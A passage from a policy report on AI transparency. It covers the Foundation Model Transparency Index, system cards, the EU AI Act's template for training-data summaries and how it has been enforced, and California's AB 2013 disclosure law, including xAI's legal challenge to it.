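### Reputation and customers

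The Index has no legal force, so it relies on companies caring about their scores. Some clearly do. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the company's 23-point lead over the runner-up. The Index also led some companies to disclose for the first time how they prevent theft of their models, and eight of the 13 companies now disclose this.

A simpler option for low scorers is not to take part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined in 2025 and received no score. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

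Wan and colleagues find that scores differ most by type of customer. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged 22.5. The proposed explanation is that a business takes on some of the risk when it builds a product on another company's model, so it asks for details about data and testing that few consumers could use.

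All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which probably raised their scores. But Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and averaged only 36, so this can't explain the whole gap. Amazon doesn't fit the theory, because it scored 39, slightly less than Google. One company that refused to take part even said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused businesses.

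The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have middling scores, between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. This is hard to test with only five companies, but it would explain why public rankings haven't pushed the best-known developers beyond middling scores.

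IBM earned all 34 points for the inputs to its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Incentives shared by the whole industry can't explain that gap, and Wan and colleagues conclude that each company's own choices matter a great deal. IBM may also have had less to lose by disclosing. It said its model cost about $10 million, and the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

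### The reasons companies give

Competition is the most direct reason companies withhold information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and withheld to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google did not disclose how much computing power it had used, arguing that competitors could combine the figure with other facts to work out its methods, and that attackers might use the same facts to find weaknesses.

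Google also cites security as a reason for withholding details of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes Google's concern about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a full list of websites, but it's much less convincing for the total amount of data or the mix of languages. On both of these, Google replied only, "We do not disclose this." The EU's compulsory form, which Google (2026) later filled in, requires the amount of text only in very broad bands. IBM publishes the names of its training datasets.

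In the explanations that Wan and colleagues quote, no company mentions legal exposure. The researchers infer this concern from the copyright lawsuits over training data, and suggest that publishing risk tests could also help people harmed by a model sue its developer. Companies are unlikely to admit either concern in a public report, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't have it.

The Index is the strongest evidence so far that companies withhold information because they gain by it. Some of the best-staffed developers leave large gaps in their answers, mostly in commercially and legally sensitive areas. Developers may lack the time or facts to answer some questions, such as how business customers use a model, but that hardly explains why OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power.

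### System cards and the law

The large developers now publish much of their information in system cards or long model cards, whose contents vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas*, also from December 2025, compared the documents for five leading models. Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attacks. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, several of them by outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint.

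Across these documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face, the researchers found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, and even licence information appeared under eight. Software that looks for a section by name will therefore miss a lot of what developers have written.

The researchers then built an automatic scoring system that searches for public information about a model. Three language models vote on whether each topic is described in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap in disclosure concerned tests for deceptive behaviour, for which the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

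xAI did well in this ranking, with about 80%, although the Index gave it 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* assigns 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks and only 15% to data. The Index, by contrast, devotes about a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, for which xAI earned almost nothing. The *Atlas* also covers newer xAI models. A company can therefore choose the ranking that suits it, and a buyer who sees only one could get the wrong impression.

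Uniform wording doesn't necessarily make the documents more useful. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* and its card for o3 both mention "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality". The Index gave no points for the phrase because it doesn't list the methods OpenAI used.

Developers also differ in when they publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses (Fortune, 2025). But Kahn and Nolan (2025) found that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a public preview of the model, and one governance expert called the card "meager".

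Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B used less than a hundredth of that, so the law doesn't cover it.

The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card. They may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

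The law should prevent delays like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It will help less with comparison, because it prescribes no template and lets developers choose their own tests. It also doesn't require them to disclose anything about training data, the subject where companies scored lowest in the Index.

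## The European Union's template for training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act prescribes the form of disclosure, which California's law leaves to developers. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

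### A separate document for each reader

Article 53 of the Act sorts readers into groups, much as Pushkarna and colleagues did at Google, and gives each group its own document. The AI Office and national authorities can request a technical file. Developers who build the model into their own products get information about what it can and can't do. Everyone else gets the training-data summary, under Article 53(1)(d). Developers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

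For the technical file and the downstream information, developers can follow the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025. Its *Model Documentation Form* brings all the information together, with crosses beside each item to show which of the AI Office, national authorities and downstream developers should receive it. A company should give downstream developers their items without waiting for a request. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks and states its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

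This serves different readers conveniently, because the developer records each fact once and releases it to the readers marked with a cross. But somebody has to decide which readers need which facts. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that a draft of the form kept a model's architecture, its energy use and the developer's data management practices from downstream developers. The sepsis company's engineer is a downstream developer when she builds a language model into her tool to read nurses' notes, and she would want to know how the model's maker had managed the data. Patients and the rural hospital's buyer have no right to see any of the form.

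### What the public summary must contain

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to use it took effect. According to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission drew on more than 430 consultation responses for the first version, and 111 organisations and individuals commented on a later draft. The final template is about six pages long and has three parts.

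The first part identifies the developer, the model and any earlier model it was built from. The developer then ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the text datasets of two models in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of 10,000. The developer also gives the date of the newest data and the languages covered, but needs to describe regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is relevant and readily available.

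The second part covers the sources, and the required detail varies a great deal:

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it, and what it contains |
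| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Websites the developer crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages or works |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
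| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and some information about any others | How much it used |
| Anything else | A description in the developer's own words | Names and amounts |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

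In the third part, the developer need only describe in general terms how it respected copyright holders who had opted out of data mining and what it did to remove illegal content.

The Commission says it chose these levels of detail to protect trade secrets. It asks for very little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about their own contracts. This makes sense for a publisher checking its own books, but it doesn't help anyone else. Suppose the maker of the engineer's language model had bought hospital records from a data broker. If the deal wasn't public, the summary could mention only English-language text containing personal data, and the engineer wouldn't learn which hospitals it came from. The template also doesn't ask what share of the data each source contributed.

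The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website outside the top 10%.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model, on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they later train the model on data that changes the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider has to describe only the data it added and name the original model. This should restore some of the information that goes missing when people build on each other's models on Hugging Face. Summaries for models released before August 2025 aren't due until August 2027, and may have gaps if the developer explains them.

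The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine for failing to comply at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Act doesn't require it to check whether specific works were in the training data. A well-written summary could therefore omit a source without the AI Office noticing.

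### The first five summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for published summaries in January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. A wider search found four, from the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, Hugging Face and the image-model company Bria AI. They also included a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 whose structure resembled the template, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a public summary.

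To grade the summaries, the researchers broke the template down into 242 checks, called metrics. For instance, they split the field for the developer's name and contact details into two metrics. An evaluator scored each metric 1 for sufficient, 0.5 for partly sufficient or 0 for insufficient, then multiplied the score by a weight for the metric's importance. A second evaluator checked the scores.

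Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The evaluators skipped questions that didn't apply, such as follow-ups about synthetic data if the developer had used none. They counted optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who disclosed more than the minimum.

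| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The transparency scores are slightly lower than the method described in the paper would produce. For example, a plain average of the section scores would give Apertus 95.2%, so the researchers probably combined them in some other way. The ranking would be the same with a plain average.

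Most deductions for the top four were for fixable mistakes. Hugging Face left out one field about synthetic data and put the answer in the next field. SpeakLeash referred readers to research papers for details that belonged in the summary.

Microsoft's document had more serious problems. Microsoft answered one question about its data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data. Its document and Apertus's both scored 87% for transparency on the section for the document as a whole, which covers things like layout and version details, but on public datasets Microsoft's scored 3.7% and Apertus's scored 100%. However, Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so no summary was due until 2027.

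A high grade mostly means that a developer completed the form properly, which is easier with simple data. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it could answer "no" to most questions and had to give little detail on the rest. Its summary earned an A for usefulness, but a photographer still couldn't learn from the template's fields which agencies had supplied the pictures. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they scored correctness without being able to confirm that the answers were true.

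Blankvoort and colleagues judged usefulness themselves, and acknowledge that they didn't test the summaries or their scoring with copyright holders, regulators or other intended readers. Mozilla, Gahntz's employer, funded the study and had earlier helped to propose a stricter template, which may have influenced what the researchers considered important. But they graded four of the five summaries favourably, which suggests that they weren't looking for reasons to fail them all.

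### What the largest developers published instead

Several of the largest developers had released new models since the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) collected what three of them, all signatories of the Code of Practice, had published about training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had a single sentence mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. Google and Mistral each wrote a short paragraph listing similar categories. None of these passages named a dataset or gave a size.

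Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for open data, suggests that the companies were waiting for someone else to publish first, since the AI Office couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, give a similar explanation and argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too.

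The comparison is a little unfair because Apertus and SmolLM3 relied on public datasets and used no data from their developers' own crawlers or users, which left much less to describe. A company with its own crawlers, dozens of licences and several consumer products has to collect facts from many departments, and probably has lawyers review every line. This extra work can explain a delay of some months at most. It doesn't explain why companies with thousands of employees published a sentence or a paragraph when the law required a form.

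Open Future also suspects that the largest developers all train on much the same public material and that they don't want to admit it. Lists of the websites they crawled would help test this, but the large developers haven't published them.

### After enforcement began

Shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found completed templates for 11 models from seven developers. On 7 August, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, reported 39 summaries and 20 models that it thought were missing one. It had evaluated 38 of the 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Maynard may have missed a few, but the timing strongly suggests that many companies had been waiting for the deadline.

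The summaries were hard to find, although the Commission's notice calls for them to be in a clearly visible place. The lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. A summary that specialists struggle to find is of little use to a musician or journalist who wants to know whether a company used their work.

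The summaries also often lacked detail. Most developers reported using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody can look up which pages were included. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. The template explicitly asks for the main domains crawled, but the lab found that no developer had listed them.

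A lack of time or facts is unlikely to explain this last omission, because a company that crawls the web can count how much it took from each site. The missing answer would also be the most useful one for anyone considering a lawsuit. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped. These findings therefore fit the explanation that companies gain by withholding information.

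On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

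The requests covered copyright as well as security. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission appears to have started with missing forms and unanswered questions, and left summaries with too little detail for later. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering.

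The number of summaries has kept growing, and by early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80. Microsoft accounts for 20 of them, some for older models whose summaries aren't due until 2027. In August the lab had found summaries from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published them too.

The list of missing summaries has also grown, from 20 models to 46, as companies released new models and the lab looked at more existing ones. Developers are publishing far more summaries, but they don't seem to be keeping up with the number of models. Of the models on the lab's lists, 66% had a summary in August and 63% in December.

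The lab had graded 64 of the 80:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All the A grades went to small or publicly backed developers, most of them European, such as the French company Pleias. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and every one from Google, Mistral and xAI got a C.

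IBM came top of the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the lab couldn't find a summary for any IBM model and has four on its list of models with missing summaries. OpenAI reveals much less than IBM but has published at least seven summaries. Judging companies by whether they had published summaries would therefore rank OpenAI above IBM.

The AI Office was still investigating compliance in early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace of the office's enforcement and the resources behind it. So far, the prospect of a check has been enough to get many companies to publish something. Whether it will also make the summaries more informative depends on whether the AI Office rejects vague ones, such as those without a list of domains.

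### Why one template produced such different documents

Developers answer the same questions in their summaries, but the summaries are still hard to compare, partly because the Act's preamble says that the template should let developers write in narrative form. One company can therefore describe a kind of data in a sentence while another takes a page and includes different facts. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this freedom made the summaries harder to score, and that the template gave too little guidance on what a good answer looks like.

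Developers also differ in which models they cover with a single summary. The Commission lets several models share one if the contents would be identical. Google published one summary for broad families of Gemini and Gemma models, although, according to the AI Accountability Lab, their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often differed in important ways. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for the related models Sol and Terra. This may be legal if OpenAI built Sol from Luna using the same data, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

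Some of the template's instructions are ambiguous. It asks for the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) notes that developers could read this as one list for all their data or as separate lists for text, images and video. The template also doesn't specify how to compare the size of different types of data. Video sites would dominate a combined list ranked by file size, while news sites and forums could top one ranked by token count. Open Future and Mozilla had proposed a separate list for each type of data. Better wording would help in future, but the ambiguity can't explain why developers left the list out altogether.

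Developers could also choose their own file format. Maynard found the template published in five ways, including a PDF report from Google, PDFs of the form from Meta and OpenAI, and a text file from Microsoft. Hugging Face used an interactive page, and Maynard had to copy the answers out of the page's source code. There was also no official list of summaries. The Commission had said it aimed to offer the template as an online form. A form that saved every answer in the same machine-readable fields on a public site would have greatly reduced both problems.

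Even uniform answers aren't always informative. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's flagship models, and SmolLM3, which is small enough to run on a laptop, both fall into the top range for text. A yes-or-no question about training on user data was more informative. OpenAI and Meta answered that they had done so, while the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face answered that they hadn't. Someone choosing a chatbot can understand and use these answers if they find the summary.

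Much of this looseness was deliberate. The Commission wanted a simple form that protected trade secrets and didn't burden small companies. Open Future blames industry lobbying, and both explanations could be true. Developers can complete the resulting form without disclosing much about their training data.

### The delay for high-risk systems

The Act's documentation duties for high-risk AI systems matter more to the rural hospital's buyer. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring and those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Their developers will have to prepare a technical file for the authorities and instructions for deployers. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, how well it works for particular groups of people, and the human oversight it needs.

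The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Late technical standards were a major reason. The Act sets out in general terms what the documentation must cover and leaves much of the detail, such as how to measure accuracy or test for bias, to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law. The standards weren't ready in time, so companies would have had to write their documentation without knowing what the authorities would accept. For training-data summaries, the AI Office avoided this problem by writing the template itself.

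The sepsis tool would most likely count as a medical device, so a European hospital couldn't rely on the AI Act to get these instructions until August 2028.

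## California's training-data law: disclosure without a template

California also requires a public summary of training data, but it gives developers no template and names no official to read the summaries. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who has to publish, and what

AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or video. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). A developer is any person, company, or state or local agency that builds such a system for the public or substantially modifies one, which can include fine-tuning someone else's model. Developers must post documentation about their training data on their own websites before Californians can use a new system or a major update. This requirement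 applies to free and paid systems released since January 2022.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, as well as national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The sepsis tool falls outside the law because it predicts a risk and doesn't generate content. Adding a language model that writes summaries for doctors might not change this, because the law's definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff.

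The law requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics, but doesn't define the term. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators adopted this wording in place of a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. ECJ argues that a single summary of all the data may defeat the law's purpose, since readers couldn't tell who supplied which dataset. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, finds it unclear in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure* whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

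AB 2013 also sets no clear upper limit on what developers must disclose, because its 12 topics follow the words "including, but not limited to". It has no exemption for trade secrets, unlike SB 53, California's later law on frontier models.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty. Lawyers expect the state to rely on its general Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

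### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words:

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
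| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some are in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | No direct answer, only the mention of partners |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
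| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018 until now |
| When it first used them | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's disclosure touches on nearly every topic but names no datasets. The date it gives for first use is puzzling, because the company released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI may be counting only data for systems that the law covers. Its answer on copyright is also oddly tentative, since the company has a contract with the Associated Press and presumably knows that some of its data are protected.

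Anthropic's disclosure is longer. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the critic Tyler Johnston goes through it topic by topic. Anthropic gave the amount of data as "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's figure is probably too low by a factor of a thousand or more. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model. He found no dates of first use in either the disclosure or the card.

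Johnston also compared the disclosure with what was already known about the company. Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and court cases revealed that it had downloaded pirated books. The disclosure mentions neither fact and states only that the data "may include" material covered by other people's intellectual property rights.

Johnston suspects that Claude wrote all of Anthropic's disclosure, based on its style and the result of an AI detector. More tellingly, when he gave Claude the text of the law and asked for a vague disclosure for an imaginary company, some of the phrases it produced nearly matched Anthropic's. If someone can write much of a disclosure without knowing anything about the data, readers can't learn much from it. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

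Google published one brief statement for products ranging from its advertising tools to Gemini. It was more direct than OpenAI on one point, stating that some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, numbers its answers to match the topics in the law, which makes them easy to find. But it describes the purpose of the data as furthering the company's mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

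OpenAI's and Anthropic's vague early answers could in practice become the template that the law lacks. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, reports that many developers appeared to be waiting for the largest companies to publish and would probably follow their approach.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

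A rival that learns of a useful dataset can get it without theft, by buying the same data or sending its own crawler to the same site. The complaint, as described in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, gives the example of OpenAI discovering an important dataset that xAI uses and OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and xAI would do the same in OpenAI's place. A one-line disclosure could therefore wipe out an advantage that took months of searching and testing to gain, and the information couldn't become secret again even if a court later struck down the law. xAI considers the forced disclosure an unconstitutional taking of its property.

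The open-ended wording of AB 2013 helps xAI's argument that the law is too vague. A developer that lists only the kinds of sources it used can't be sure that the state won't demand their names, and it can't rely on an exemption for trade secrets.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI doubts that consumers would benefit from the information, but says competitors would know how to use it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) want more effective transparency rules, but they also note that AB 2013 leaves unclear how the information would help consumers.

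California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state can require more easily than other kinds of speech. It says they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI has also posted a Californian disclosure that lists broad groups of sources. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the EU, lists scientific text, legal documents, social media posts and source code. These disclosures weaken xAI's claim that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals, although naming a particular dataset still could.

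On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted, and found that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

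Forrest's question is awkward for California because the state's defence relies on the law demanding very little. If the state wins on that basis, developers could cite its own arguments when it asks for more detail. If xAI wins, other laws may be at risk. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a ruling could nullify existing and future transparency requirements. The court may also rule partly for each side. In November it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

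### Why a precise answer is expensive

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data. Violations of California's Unfair Competition Law carry a civil penalty of up to $2,500 each, so a developer would need at least 600,000 violations to owe as much. AB 2013 doesn't specify how to count violations, so the total penalty would be almost nothing if they were counted per model but could be large if they were counted per user.

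For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million, which is at least comparable to a large copyright settlement.

Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally prefer breaking the disclosure law to exposing themselves to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. For example, if a developer in California trained a model on a pirated collection of books, naming the collection would give every author in it evidence for a lawsuit, while writing that the data "may include" copyrighted material would most likely have no consequences.

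Authors can't easily change this calculation themselves. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, an author would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not because it used her book. If she won, she could get a court order or restitution but not the civil penalty. She could recover much more in a copyright suit, but to bring one she needs to know whether the developer used her book, and the disclosure leaves that out.

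A developer that publishes a full list of its training data today also can't know what it may owe for it in five years, because courts disagree about when training on copyrighted work is lawful. A Californian judge found that Meta's use of books was fair. The authors who sued asked for permission to appeal and pointed to conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

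Even in court, getting a complete list can be difficult. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Some Californian legislators have tried to increase the financial risk of not disclosing training data. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners who didn't receive a list of their works sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). He argued that companies were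 increasingly working with rights holders anyway.

All this supports the explanation that companies gain by withholding information. But the answers are also vague on topics that carry little legal risk, such as how the data serve the system's purpose. A lack of checking explains those answers better.

### What an author would need to know

Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose the specification gap. To find it, they divide data transparency into levels. The examples here apply their levels to the sepsis data:

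| Level | What the reader gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, kinds of source, personal or copyrighted content, processing | "Records of adult hospital patients" |
| 1b. Supply chain | Who collected, sold, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | The agreements with the two city hospitals |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular item is in the data | Whether the company used one patient's record |
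| 2b. Subset access | A sample of the data | A thousand anonymised records |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | Every record |

AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their data, which covers most of level 1a and parts of level 1b, such as licensing and dates of collection. It doesn't require them to name the firms that labelled the data or reveal what they paid the workers.

The researchers then list 14 goals that data transparency might serve and work out the minimum level each requires. One goal is copyright protection, which they think requires at least membership access. An author who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her novel will read in its disclosure that it used public data and data from partners, some of which may be protected by copyright. This could be true whether or not her novel was included. Adding "books" to the list of sources wouldn't help, because a developer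 can train on a million books without using hers.

The name of a dataset would help her more if somebody had published its contents, because she could then search them for her title. This is one reason it matters whether developers answer the question about "sources or owners" with names or categories. But many collections are private, and for those she would need a way to submit her title or a passage and learn whether the collection includes it.

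Such a service would need to define what counts as a match. A search for exact sentences could find a quotation in a review and report that the novel was in the training data. It could also miss a translation or a badly scanned copy. Someone with access to the training data would also have to check the developer's answers.

Questioning the model is a poor substitute for disclosure. A model may never reproduce any of a book it was trained on. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models completed, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data. Even reliable confirmation that a model was trained on her book would help the author only if the courts decided that using it without permission was unlawful.

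Three more goals on the list require access to data. People who want to know whether a model was trained on their name and likeness need membership access, as do researchers checking whether test questions were in the training data. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample or the full dataset.

For the remaining ten goals, descriptions are enough in principle. One of these goals is judging whether to trust a prediction about yourself, as the patient with suspected sepsis must. He needs to know that the data came from two city hospitals, but he doesn't need to see any records. Specific, honest answers at level 1 would already serve many readers, so the specification gap can't explain everything that is wrong with the Californian disclosures. However, the list of goals and levels reflects the researchers' own analysis, which they didn't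 test with authors, patients or auditors.

They hope technology can narrow the gap without making companies publish their data. An author could plant a canary, a unique piece of text, in copies of her work and later test whether a model had learned it. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset before training, then prove it had used nothing else. This would partly meet xAI's objection, because competitors wouldn't see the data. But a copy of a novel with one changed word would have a different hash, so comparing hashes wouldn't identify it.

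### The comparison with food labels

Supporters of laws like AB 2013 often compare them to nutrition labels. Tech Policy Press's *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* points out that food manufacturers resisted labels for decades and accuses xAI of "running the same playbook". Shen and colleagues studied how well US food labels work and found them a discouraging model.

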